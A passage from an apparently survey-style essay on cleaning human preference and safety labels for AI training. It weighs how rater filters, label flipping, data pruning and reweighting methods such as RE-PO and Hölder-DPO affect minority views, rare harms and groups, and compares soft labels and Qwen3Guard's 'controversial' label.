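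Checking raters against their own answers is fairer to dissenters, though it may still affect some groups more than others. The PluriHarms results are mostly reassuring about demographic groups. The average inconsistency ratio was below 1, and the estimated differences for women and Black raters were under 0.05, too small to be statistically reliable. Politics, education and income didn't predict the ratio either.

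The filter affects different points of view much less evenly. Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so excluding them would remove mainly permissive raters and make the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that unstable judgements are more often permissive. It could also come from the ratio itself, which compares ratings of different prompts rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt.

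Imagine two raters who score every prompt either 0 or 100 and never change their minds. The strict one gives 100 to 90% of the self-harm prompts and 60% of all prompts. The permissive one gives 100 to 50% of the self-harm prompts and 20% of all prompts. The variance is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share that gets 100, so the ratios are

strict: (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38

permissive: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.56

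The permissive rater seems four times as inconsistent, although both raters apply a fixed standard. The bias would reverse on themes milder than average, so it is hard to say how much of the correlation it explains. Repeating some prompts word for word would avoid the problem.

Simple checks for careless work can also affect some groups more than others. In DICES, the 19 dropped raters included people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. By the paper's counts, the check removed 14 of 61 men (23%) but 5 of 62 women (8%). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. The check also removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

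The removals may all have been justified, since rushing is a sign of careless work rather than a different opinion. But if men rate the same answers as less toxic than women do, as Ali and colleagues found, dropping three times as many men as women would change some majority labels. Recruiting replacements from the same group would fix this without keeping careless work.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

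The cheapest method is to train on every rating a developer has already paid for. Ali and colleagues compared this with four ways of reducing the ratings to one per answer. They used DPO to train seven models on each version of the data and had another language model score the toxicity of the models' answers.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
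| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Requiring unanimity did worst, but it also left very little data, since raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers. The majority vote's poor result is more informative. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, and an average doesn't record who disagreed or whether anyone did. The benefit may come from the strength of the ratings. If three people rate an answer's toxicity at 3, 3 and 5, the majority label is 3, while the rounded average is 4. The goal of lower toxicity also suits stricter raters, so the experiment doesn't show that the models represent minority views in general.

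A reward model can also predict a range of scores instead of a single one. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on all the raters' judgements, and it was better than ordinary reward models at recognising pairs on which people disagree, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method needs several raters for each training pair, and it predicts how divided people are but not who holds which view.

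Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes further by predicting how each individual rater would label a new example. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts its verdict. According to Ali and colleagues, modelling individuals helps recover minority views that majority voting loses. The developer still has to decide whose view should win, but must do so openly and can change the decision later without collecting new labels. In the opening example, a jury that mirrors the ten raters would still vote 7–3 for "safe". The verdict would change only if the developer gave the religious minority more seats or let fewer votes decide.

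In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues showed language models 100 prompts with one person's ratings and asked them to predict that person's ratings of 50 other prompts. GPT-5 was off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 25.6 when it saw the average ratings of all 100 people instead and 38.6 for random guesses. Giving models a written summary of the person's values worked worse than giving them the ratings. There may not be much room for improvement, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that a rater's own scores on two similar PluriHarms prompts differed by 16.3 points on average.

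Cost is the main obstacle to using large panels of raters. The median DICES rater spent two minutes on a conversation, so 123 raters needed about four hours in total for each one. At the $15 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, that would cost about $62 per conversation, compared with $2.50 for five raters. For 100,000 conversations, it would cost roughly $6 million instead of $250,000. A developer could afford large panels only for a sample, perhaps the conversations on which a small panel disagrees.

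Methods that adjust for groups need less data per person. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a model that estimates each rater's competence while allowing for systematic differences between groups, so it can reduce noise but keep genuine disagreement. However, the developer has to collect raters' personal details and decide which groups count, and the model could still give a low competence estimate to a rater who disagrees with their own group.

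### Disputed values and factual danger

Whether a minority label deserves protection also depends on the question it answers. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response is a refusal, the other suggests some methods, and the raters disagree about which is better. In Anscombe's terms, this disagreement is inherent variation, not error, and no further evidence would show either side's label to be mistaken.

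Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether a dose of a medicine can kill. If nine raters in ten call an answer about dosage safe and the tenth, a pharmacist, recognises the dose as lethal, the majority is wrong, and automated cleaning that removes the pharmacist's label removes the only correct one. But if three raters in ten call a sound answer about a vaccine unsafe because they believe a false rumour, the majority is right, and keeping the three labels would teach the model a falsehood. The pharmacist and the three raters would each give the same answer if asked again, so neither counting votes nor repeating the question can show which minority is right. Someone has to check the claim itself.

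Expert labels can mix facts with policy. The DICES experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so when they called a conversation unsafe and the crowd did not, they may have spotted a danger that others missed, or they may have applied a stricter rule. Even specialists cannot determine some facts. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Whether an answer would help or harm a suicidal user is a factual question, but the psychiatrists who rated it would never learn what the user did next.

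Developers can at least ask raters separately whether someone who followed the answer could get hurt and whether a chatbot ought to give it. DICES does some of this, with separate questions about harm, bias and politics, although its overall verdict combines them. With separate answers, developers can send factual disputes to someone able to check them. For disputes about values, they can keep the full spread of votes or use a separate label. One rater's warning about a lethal dose is worth a few minutes of a pharmacist's time, even if 19 in 20 such warnings turn out to be false.

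## What happens to rare cases and small groups after cleaning

If a cleaning program deletes the pharmacist's warning and others like it, the trained model may get worse at recognising lethal doses, but the usual tests probably won't show it. Suppose 1% of requests are of a rare kind, and cleaning raises the model's failure rate on them from 10% to 60%. The overall failure rate rises by only half a percentage point. If cleaning also lowers the failure rate on all other requests from 10% to 9%, the overall rate improves to about 9.5%, and the developer will reasonably conclude that cleaning worked.

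Small tests make the damage even harder to see. Yeh and Li used 200 prompts when they had GPT-4o compare models. A random test of that size contains two requests of the rare kind on average, and 13% of such tests contain none. When a test contains exactly two, a model that fails 60% of rare requests still gets both right 16% of the time, while a model that fails 10% of them gets at least one wrong 19% of the time. Twenty rare requests would be enough to tell the models apart, since the first would be expected to fail 12 and the second two. But finding 20 by random sampling takes about 2,000 prompts.

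### Why a single example can matter

A few deletions can do this much damage if the model has nothing else from which to learn the rare kind. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built a theory around this situation. It treats a dataset as a mixture of many distinct kinds of example, a few of them common and most of them rare. It also assumes that a model can't do well on a kind until it has seen at least one example. In a long-tailed dataset, where rare kinds together make up a large share of the data, many kinds occur exactly once. To get such an example right, a model often has to memorise its label, which Feldman defines by comparing two training runs:

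memorisation = P(right after training with the example) − P(right after training without it)

Memorising a label is worthwhile if the same kind of example will turn up again. If a dataset has *n* examples, a kind that makes up about one part in *n* of all cases will probably turn up again, but a far rarer kind probably won't. Feldman's central point is that a single example doesn't show which kind it is. To benefit from memorising the more common kind, a model has to memorise both, and a cleaner that deletes isolated examples will lose both.

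The cost of failing to learn one such example is the average frequency of the kinds that occur once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n − 1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n − 1)]

Here α is a kind's share of all cases, and E is an average over kinds. The denominator is proportional to the chance that a kind occurs exactly once. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that a model fails to learn adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the model's error. With ten possible labels, a model that learns none of them adds about seven percentage points to its error, and the best achievable error is about 15%.

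Wrong labels reduce the value of learning isolated examples but don't eliminate it. Feldman multiplies that value by the margin by which the given label is more likely to be right than any other. If there are two possible labels and 30% of the given labels are wrong at random, the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so learning an isolated example is worth 40% of what it would be with perfect labels. But when an example with a suspect label has many similar examples, the model can learn the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

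The theory therefore supports deleting suspect labels in well-covered regions and keeping isolated ones. A cleaning program may not be able to tell the two apart, because a rare example like the pesticide question can be embedded in a crowded region. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, also cautions that memorising many errors may lower performance, and that it is unclear how well some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

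### Deleting influential photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the photographs, and for each photograph compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This avoided leaving out one photograph at a time and retraining, which would have taken millions of runs.

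The researchers found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test photographs, 774 of which depended that heavily on only one training photograph. The researchers then deleted the influential training photographs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained new networks.

| Test photographs | Accuracy, full training set | Accuracy after deletion |
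|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 affected | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Nearly all of the overall loss came from the 888 affected photographs. Feldman and Zhang had picked them because they depended on the deleted ones, so the 27-point fall shows how concentrated the damage can be but doesn't indicate the effect of ordinary cleaning. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these were unrelated photographs of similar-looking things.

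A cleaner that measures each example's loss using a model not trained on that example would probably flag many memorised examples, since models get these wrong unless they train on them. Feldman and Zhang found that the photographs with the highest memorisation scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a score of at least 0.3. Deleting them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for deleting the same number at random. As a group, the examples that looked most like errors therefore contributed more to accuracy than ordinary ones, even though some were errors. That might not hold for preference data, where wrong labels are much more common.

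*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A model that has learned one example with an obscure slang term and another with an obscure drug might cope better with a request that mentions both.

### Average and worst-class accuracy

Developers also prune training data, which means deleting some of it to save computing time. Researchers have measured the effect on individual classes more often for pruning than for label cleaning. An early paper, *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), reports that training on a selected 80% of ImageNet left accuracy nearly unchanged on most classes and lowered it very slightly on the hardest ones.

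Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found much larger differences when they pruned more heavily. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, had arguably the best average accuracy for one type of network on CIFAR-100 but did very badly on the worst class. When it kept only a tenth of the data, it deleted some classes entirely, and these tended to be ones that were already difficult for the network. The method keeps examples whose labels the network predicts with fluctuating confidence during training. Confidence doesn't fluctuate much for labels that the network never learns to predict, so the method probably discards many of the same examples as a cleaner that removes "hard to learn" ones.

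Vysogorets and colleagues' own method keeps more of the difficult classes. If *r* is the accuracy on a class and *d* the share of the whole dataset to keep, then

share of the class to keep = d × (1 − r) / average error rate

The method keeps a larger share of the classes with lower accuracy, and picks the examples within each class at random. For example, if two classes are the same size, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and half the data is to be kept, it keeps 20% of the easy class and 80% of the hard one. When it removed half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, and average accuracy fell by less than six points.

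Deleting data can therefore help the weakest class, provided the developer decides in advance how much each class may lose. How much is deleted overall also matters. Vysogorets and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing only 10% to 20% of the data, using a score based on difficulty, improved accuracy on weak classes. Quotas by class still don't protect rare kinds of examples within a class, such as coded threats. Most pruning methods also treat the labels as correct, and many discard easy examples rather than suspicious ones.

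### Label repair and fairness between groups

In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured how cleaning three kinds of data problem affects different groups of people. They used five public datasets: two on income from US census data (48,844 and 378,817 records), two on credit (150,000 and 1,000) and one on heart disease (70,000). They compared groups by sex, race or age, and by combinations of these, such as white men with Black women. They evaluated 26,400 models of three fairly simple types: logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees.

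| Problem | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Empty fields | Fill in the mean, median, most common value or a placeholder |
| Outliers | Three standard deviations from the mean, a similar rule based on the middle half of the values, or a program that looks for unusual records | Replace with the mean, median or most common value |
| Wrong labels | Confident learning | Flip the label |

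Guha and colleagues first checked whether errors were more common in disadvantaged groups. Missing values were more common in those groups in four of six comparisons. For the other problems they found no general pattern, and in most comparisons the program flagged a larger share of labels in the privileged group. Because the true labels are unknown, the researchers could not rule out that the detectors mainly find the kinds of error that affect the majority.

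They then measured fairness with several statistics, two of which matter most here. Equal opportunity compares recall between groups, which for loans is the share of creditworthy applicants who are approved. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. A repair can improve one and worsen the other, as in this invented example with 100 creditworthy applicants in each group.

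| | Privileged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before repair | 80% (80 approved) | 60% (60 approved) | 20 points |
| Precision before repair | 80% (20 others approved) | 80% (15 others approved) | 0 points |
| Recall after repair | 90% (90 approved) | 85% (85 approved) | 5 points |
| Precision after repair | 69% (40 others approved) | 81% (20 others approved) | 12 points |

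For a guard model, equal opportunity would mean catching the same share of harmful messages in Swahili as in English. Predictive parity would mean that the messages it blocks in Swahili are as likely to be harmful as those it blocks in English.

For groups defined by a single attribute, cleaning made fairness significantly worse in 25% to 32% of settings and better in 14% to 16%, depending on the type of model. The results also varied a great deal between kinds of repair.

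| Repair | Equal opportunity better | Equal opportunity worse | Predictive parity better | Predictive parity worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 14.8% | 37.0% | 30.6% | 22.2% |
| Wrong labels | 81% | at most 19% | 33.3% | 47.6% |

Repairing outliers was the least useful method. It lowered accuracy in nearly half of the settings, and it worsened equal opportunity in 48.7% of them while improving it in only 3.7%. Flipping suspect labels raised accuracy in over 60% of settings. When the groups were combinations such as Black women, flipping labels improved equal opportunity in every setting but worsened predictive parity in two thirds of them.

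Little of the headline result concerns labels, which matters if it is quoted as a warning about label cleaning. The published percentages fit a total of 318 settings, of which 108 involve missing values, 189 outliers and only 21 wrong labels. On that count, the 81% is 17 of the 21 label settings. The label results are also the most favourable to cleaning. Guha and colleagues left the original test labels unchanged, so the gain in accuracy can't be explained by cleaned labels being easier to predict. But if the original labels were biased against a group, the fairness scores have the same bias.

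The choice of cleaning method made a large difference. Guha and colleagues counted 60 combinations of dataset, attribute, problem and fairness measure. At least one method did not worsen fairness in 53 of them, but only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. A developer who picks the most accurate method will not necessarily get one that also improves fairness.

### Filters that remove dialect and mentions of minorities

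Most of the evidence about language comes from an earlier stage of development, when programs filter web pages before a model trains on them. These filters delete whole texts instead of correcting labels, but they similarly target what looks harmful or out of place. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies from 2021 that found that removing toxic text marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), toxicity filters also made models worse at recognising toxicity, a serious drawback for a model meant to screen messages. Filters for general quality improved results on nearly all tasks.

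In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 collections of training text. They compared 16 newer filters on texts that a classifier had assigned either to this variety or to the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American texts lower scores on average, so those texts are more likely to be deleted.

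Their counts also show the effect of an older filter, a list of banned words used to make a popular collection called C4. The list reduced C4 from about 395 million documents to 365 million, and reduced the number classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604. It removed 37% of the African American Language documents, compared with under 8% of all documents.

Part of that gap comes from the classifier. Native speakers who read a sample of the documents found recognisable features of the variety in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list also partly worked as intended, since the readers judged more of the unfiltered texts inappropriate or stereotyped than of the filtered ones. This finding is weak, though, because they disagreed so much about which texts those were.

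Filters don't all favour the same groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted how many mentions of named people seven filters removed from web pages. Four of the filters show the contrast. ("Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.)

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
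|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to selected web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the harm filters, but the quality filters remove far more text and affect men more. By these figures, the last filter would raise women's share of all mentions from about 21% to 25%.

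*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), also tested guard models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% and 22%. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often, because it has no slurs against transgender people. Both guard models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

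These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Differences between groups may also come from the pages where the mentions appear. For example, 99% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans matched one filter's list of sexual terms. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged, but the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

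Developers who let guard models judge or relabel safety data could pass these tendencies on to the next model. A harmless conversation about a transgender person would then be more likely to be labeled "harmful" than a similar one about someone else.

### What is missing for alignment data

A brief search found no study that reports results for rare kinds of harm, languages or groups before and after cleaning alignment data. The closest evidence from labels on harmful text comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found a large improvement with Docta on rare kinds of toxicity, but their test left out every comment whose label had changed.

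Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) come close to a direct test in *SAFER*. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and used a second network to split a reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features. They kept 32 that clearly related to safety, such as one for content that promotes harm. They then scored each pair by how much safer the preferred answer looked on these features and deleted the lowest-scoring pairs. The reward model's safety score peaked when they had removed about 4% of the pairs, then declined. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of rare borderline cases, which is plausible, but an overall safety score can't confirm it. For comparison, Yeh and Li put the best share to remove at 20% to 30%, judging by average reward.

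Some developers delete most of their data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a pair only if GPT-4o-mini labels the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. The filter kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%) from two well-known datasets. Even if it deleted pairs at the same rate for every kind of harm, a kind with 50 pairs would be left with about six. In many of the deleted pairs, the preferred answer may still have been the better one.

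The pairs that cleaners flag can be the useful ones. A method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a minority culture only on pairs where a general reward model disagrees with the minority's label, which leaves a third to a half of the pairs. A cleaner that trusted the general model would delete exactly those pairs.

An experiment to fill the gap could work as follows.

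1. Collect 20 rare kinds of safety example, such as coded threats or requests in a language that seldom occurs in the data. Put 100 of each into a dataset of 100,000 examples and set aside another 200 of each for testing.
2. Let ordinary raters label the training examples, so that the errors are real ones. Have specialists establish the right labels separately, or members of the group concerned where the question is one of values. Do the same for 2,000 ordinary examples.
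3. Run each cleaner with budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, next to a control that deletes examples at random.
4. For each kind, count the correct labels that the cleaner deletes or flips and the wrong ones it catches.
5. Train several models on each version of the data and compare their failure rates on each kind.

With 200 test prompts of each kind, a rise in failures from 10% to 20% would be statistically significant about four times in five. Among 20 kinds, one will probably seem to change by chance, so any apparent loss needs a second test on new prompts.

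The random control would show whether a loss comes from the cleaner's choices or just from having less data. If a cleaner removes many correct labels on coded threats but the model still recognises such threats, the model has probably learned about them from web text, and the deletions matter less. The specialists would have to read about 8,000 examples. At five minutes each, that would take one person roughly 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

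## Alternatives to deleting and flipping

Until someone runs that experiment, developers must decide what to do with flagged labels without knowing which rare examples they might lose. The best choice depends on how likely a label is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When flipping pays

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged label is wrong, *F* the cost of flipping a right label and *K* the cost of keeping a wrong one. Flipping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and keeping the label has an expected cost of *pK*. Flipping is therefore cheaper when

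p > F / (F + K)

If losing a true warning is as harmful as keeping a false one, a developer should flip a label from "toxic" to "non-toxic" when the flip is more than 50% likely to be correct. When people checked Docta's changes to toxicity labels, they upheld 75% of these flips, so on that assumption the flips are worth making. If losing a true warning is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 10/11, or 91%, and the developer should leave the labels alone. Counting each false warning kept as one unit of harm, flipping 100 labels would lose 25 true warnings, for 250 units of harm, while keeping them all would leave 75 false warnings, for 75 units.

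With the same weights, a wrong flip in the other direction, from "non-toxic" to "toxic", counts as 1 and a missed warning counts as 10, so flipping is worthwhile if more than about 9% of the changes are correct. People upheld 38% of these changes, so flipping is worthwhile even though most of the flips would be wrong. A developer who mainly fears missed threats should therefore accept this less accurate set of changes and refuse the more accurate one, although the resulting model will raise many more false alarms.

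The rule also works for deletion if *F* stands for the harm of losing a correct label. That harm is close to zero for an example with thousands of near-copies, and high for one of the few examples of its kind. The chance *p* also varies between kinds of example, so a program whose changes are right 75% of the time on average might be right far less often on coded threats.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

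*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training on preference pairs without a final decision about any label. The method starts with an assumed reliability η for each rater, say 0.9, and then repeats three steps for each batch of pairs.

1. It estimates the chance *w* that each label is right, from the rater's reliability and the probability *q* that the model currently gives to the label: w = qη / (qη + (1 − q)(1 − η)).
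2. It trains the model towards the label with weight *w* and towards the opposite label with weight 1 − *w*.
3. It moves each rater's reliability towards the average *w* of that rater's labels.

The two pulls in step 2 partly cancel. With DPO, the net pull towards the label is *w* − *q*, compared with 1 − *q* in ordinary training. The ratio of the two is the weight in Xu and colleagues' formula, with ε equal to 1 − η, except that RE-PO estimates the error rate per rater rather than per pair. Cao and colleagues say that training on a very doubtful label turns towards the opposite preference. By this arithmetic, that happens only if the rater's reliability is below 0.5. Otherwise the pull is weaker but still towards the label.

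On MultiPref, a dataset labeled by 227 raters, RE-PO raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Some of the labels it rated least reliable do look wrong. In one pair, the prompt asked for a single number, and the preferred answer gave it but then rambled through a series of invented problems. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was right. The results depend on the settings, though. On another dataset, Mistral 7B's win rate was 28.5% with ordinary DPO and 35.5% with RE-PO at an initial reliability of 0.9, but only about 31% at 0.75 or 0.99.

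The reliability score reduces the influence of raters who hold minority views. Suppose the model gives a probability of 90% to 70 of a rater's 100 labels and 10% to the other 30, and that these probabilities stay fixed. The rater's reliability settles at 0.75, and the 30 disputed labels fall from 44% of their ordinary influence to 17%. The rater's other labels lose influence too, including any warning on an unrelated subject. If the model contradicts more than half of the labels, the reliability drops below 0.5 and RE-PO trains the model towards the opposite of what the rater chose. That could happen to a specialist hired to label only contested cases.

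On MultiPref, most raters had a reliability close to 1, but a minority scored much lower. Cao and colleagues consider these raters noisy. Some may simply have unusual tastes, since Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they read in MultiPref to matters such as length and format.

### Losses that ignore extreme disagreement

In ordinary DPO, a label pulls harder the less probable the model finds it. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, wanted the pull to vanish when the disagreement is extreme. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a label's influence by *q*^γ, with γ normally set to 2. Like Newcomb's smaller weights for discordant readings, this avoids a sudden cut-off, but the weight falls almost to zero. The table shows how much of a label's ordinary pull remains under each method. (Only comparisons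 within a column mean much, because the overall scale depends on other training settings.)

| Model's probability for the label | RE-PO, reliability 0.9 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a well-trained model gives wrong labels a probability near zero. That assumption suits random errors. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs of texts based on film reviews, and their method estimated that 24% were wrong. If it flagged that share of the labels, 93% of the flags would be right. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flags would then be right. The share of errors caught would rise from 55% to 86%, and the number of correct labels wrongly flipped would rise from about 170 to 690.

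They also used the method as a filter. It estimated that about a quarter of the labels in the Helpful and Harmless data were wrong, and deleting the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every training method they tried. Among the deleted pairs they read, they found many in which the request was harmful and both answers supplied information.

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats minority opinions as noise. They think this is often reasonable for removing toxicity, but inappropriate where people are forming opinions or deliberating. Their position on toxicity is hard to accept, because raters often disagree about toxicity for reasons other than carelessness.

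Whether a small weight erases a rare case depends largely on early training. In DPO, every label starts with a probability of 0.5 because the model has not yet changed, so neither method is biased against a rare label at first. If few other pairs resemble the rare case, the model may learn its label before the weight falls, which is an advantage over deletion.

A rare pair is more likely to lose its influence if it looks like many common pairs with the opposite preference. As the model learns from the common pairs, it gives the rare label a lower probability. When that probability reaches 1%, RE-PO leaves the label with 7% of its usual weight, roughly the effect of deleting 13 of every 14 such labels. Hölder-DPO leaves 0.01%, which is practically the same as deleting the label. Either method can restore the weight if the model later learns the distinction from other examples, but a pair that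 is the only one of its kind has no such examples. Both papers evaluate the trained models by average rewards or win rates, so they don't show how often rare pairs regain their weight.

### Recording the share of raters

A soft label stores the share of raters who chose each option. If three raters in ten call an answer unsafe, the dataset records a share *s* of 0.3, and training pulls *q*, the model's probability of "unsafe", towards 0.3. The net pull is *s* − *q*. This is RE-PO's formula with the raters' share in place of the model's own estimate, so the minority's share of the target cannot shrink during training.

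Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on tasks about logical inference, politeness and ambiguous photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference task and did not change significantly on the other two. Soft labels also reduced the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the raters' votes by 13%, 16% and 32%. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but that is the figure for the photographs.)

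Soft labels can also help a model detect a category that majority voting suppresses. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise unstated. Raters disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting labeled many of these "none". With soft labels, a model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% before, though the training objective changed along with the labels.

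Results on hateful and sexist comments are more mixed. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained models to sort posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Whether the models were trained on majority or soft labels, accuracy was about 80% on posts where all three raters agreed and 58% where they did not. But the test counted only the majority label as correct, so it was unlikely to show a benefit from soft labels on disputed posts. Raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive often highlighted the same words as their reason. Most of them probably read the post properly but set different thresholds for hate.

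In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) used 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect had judged each comment for sexism. Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the raters' votes on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models' accuracy at predicting the majority label hardly changed.

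The main drawback of soft labels is that they need several raters per example, and small panels give a poor estimate of the share of raters who hold a view. If 30% of the rater pool would call an answer unsafe, a panel of three has a 34% chance of including none of them, and a panel of ten has a 3% chance. The share also gives careless and considered votes the same weight, and doesn't show who held which view, as models of individual raters can. The developer still has to choose a cut-off, and a guard model that correctly predicts 0.3 will let the answer through if it blocks only above 0.5.

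### A third label for contested cases

If a dataset has only one label per example, models can roughly substitute for a panel. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using models this way to create the label "controversial" in a training set of over 1.19 million examples.

1. Several Qwen models vote on the examples that have no label yet, with a small set of human labels as a reference.
2. The developers split the data in half. On one half they train two guard models, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones, so that one is stricter than the other.
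3. Both models label the other half. Where they conflict, the example becomes "controversial". The developers then swap the halves and repeat the process.
4. They split the data again, train a larger model on each half and use it to correct errors in the other.

The pipeline therefore preserves some disagreement in step 3, but treats disagreement as noise in steps 1 and 4. The finished model gives one of three labels, and its users decide whether to treat "controversial" as unsafe or safe. These F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version, measured before the corrections in step 4, show why the choice is useful.

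| Test set | No third label | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The first two test sets follow permissive rules and the third follows a strict one, so no single boundary suits all three. On 10 of the other 11 tests, the better setting changed the score by about two points or less. Picking the better setting after seeing the results also overstates the method's benefit. The corrections in step 4 added 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The technical report attributes the gain to removing noisy labels but does not say which kinds of example changed.

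"Controversial" here means that a strict and a lenient model disagree, not necessarily that people do. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether models could pick out the comments that divided their raters. The best model scored 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly did no better than a simple word-count method. If both of Qwen3Guard's labelling models classify a coded threat as harmless, it gets the label "safe" rather than "controversial". The finished model was also weak at recognising copyright violations, which the technical report attributes to their rarity.

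### Sending labels to people

Developers can still use disagreement between models to choose which examples people should read. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two language models give conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of examples from BeaverTails. At two minutes per example and $15 an hour, paying one person to read every disputed case in a dataset of 100,000 examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The same review would cost $2 million to $4 million for a collection of 40 million pairs like the one behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, so a developer working at that scale has to be more selective.

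The developer can use the cost rule to choose which labels to review. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than both the expected cost of keeping the label, *pK*, and the expected cost of flipping it, (1 − *p*)*F*. Suppose that keeping a wrong label costs $1, flipping a right one costs $10, and a two-minute review costs 50 cents. The developer should then keep labels with less than a 50% chance of being wrong, flip those with more than a 95% chance, and review those in between. Questions of value should go to a panel instead.

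Reviewers should give their own judgement before they see the program's suggestion, or they may accept it as easily as the people in Wu's experiment accepted swapped answers.

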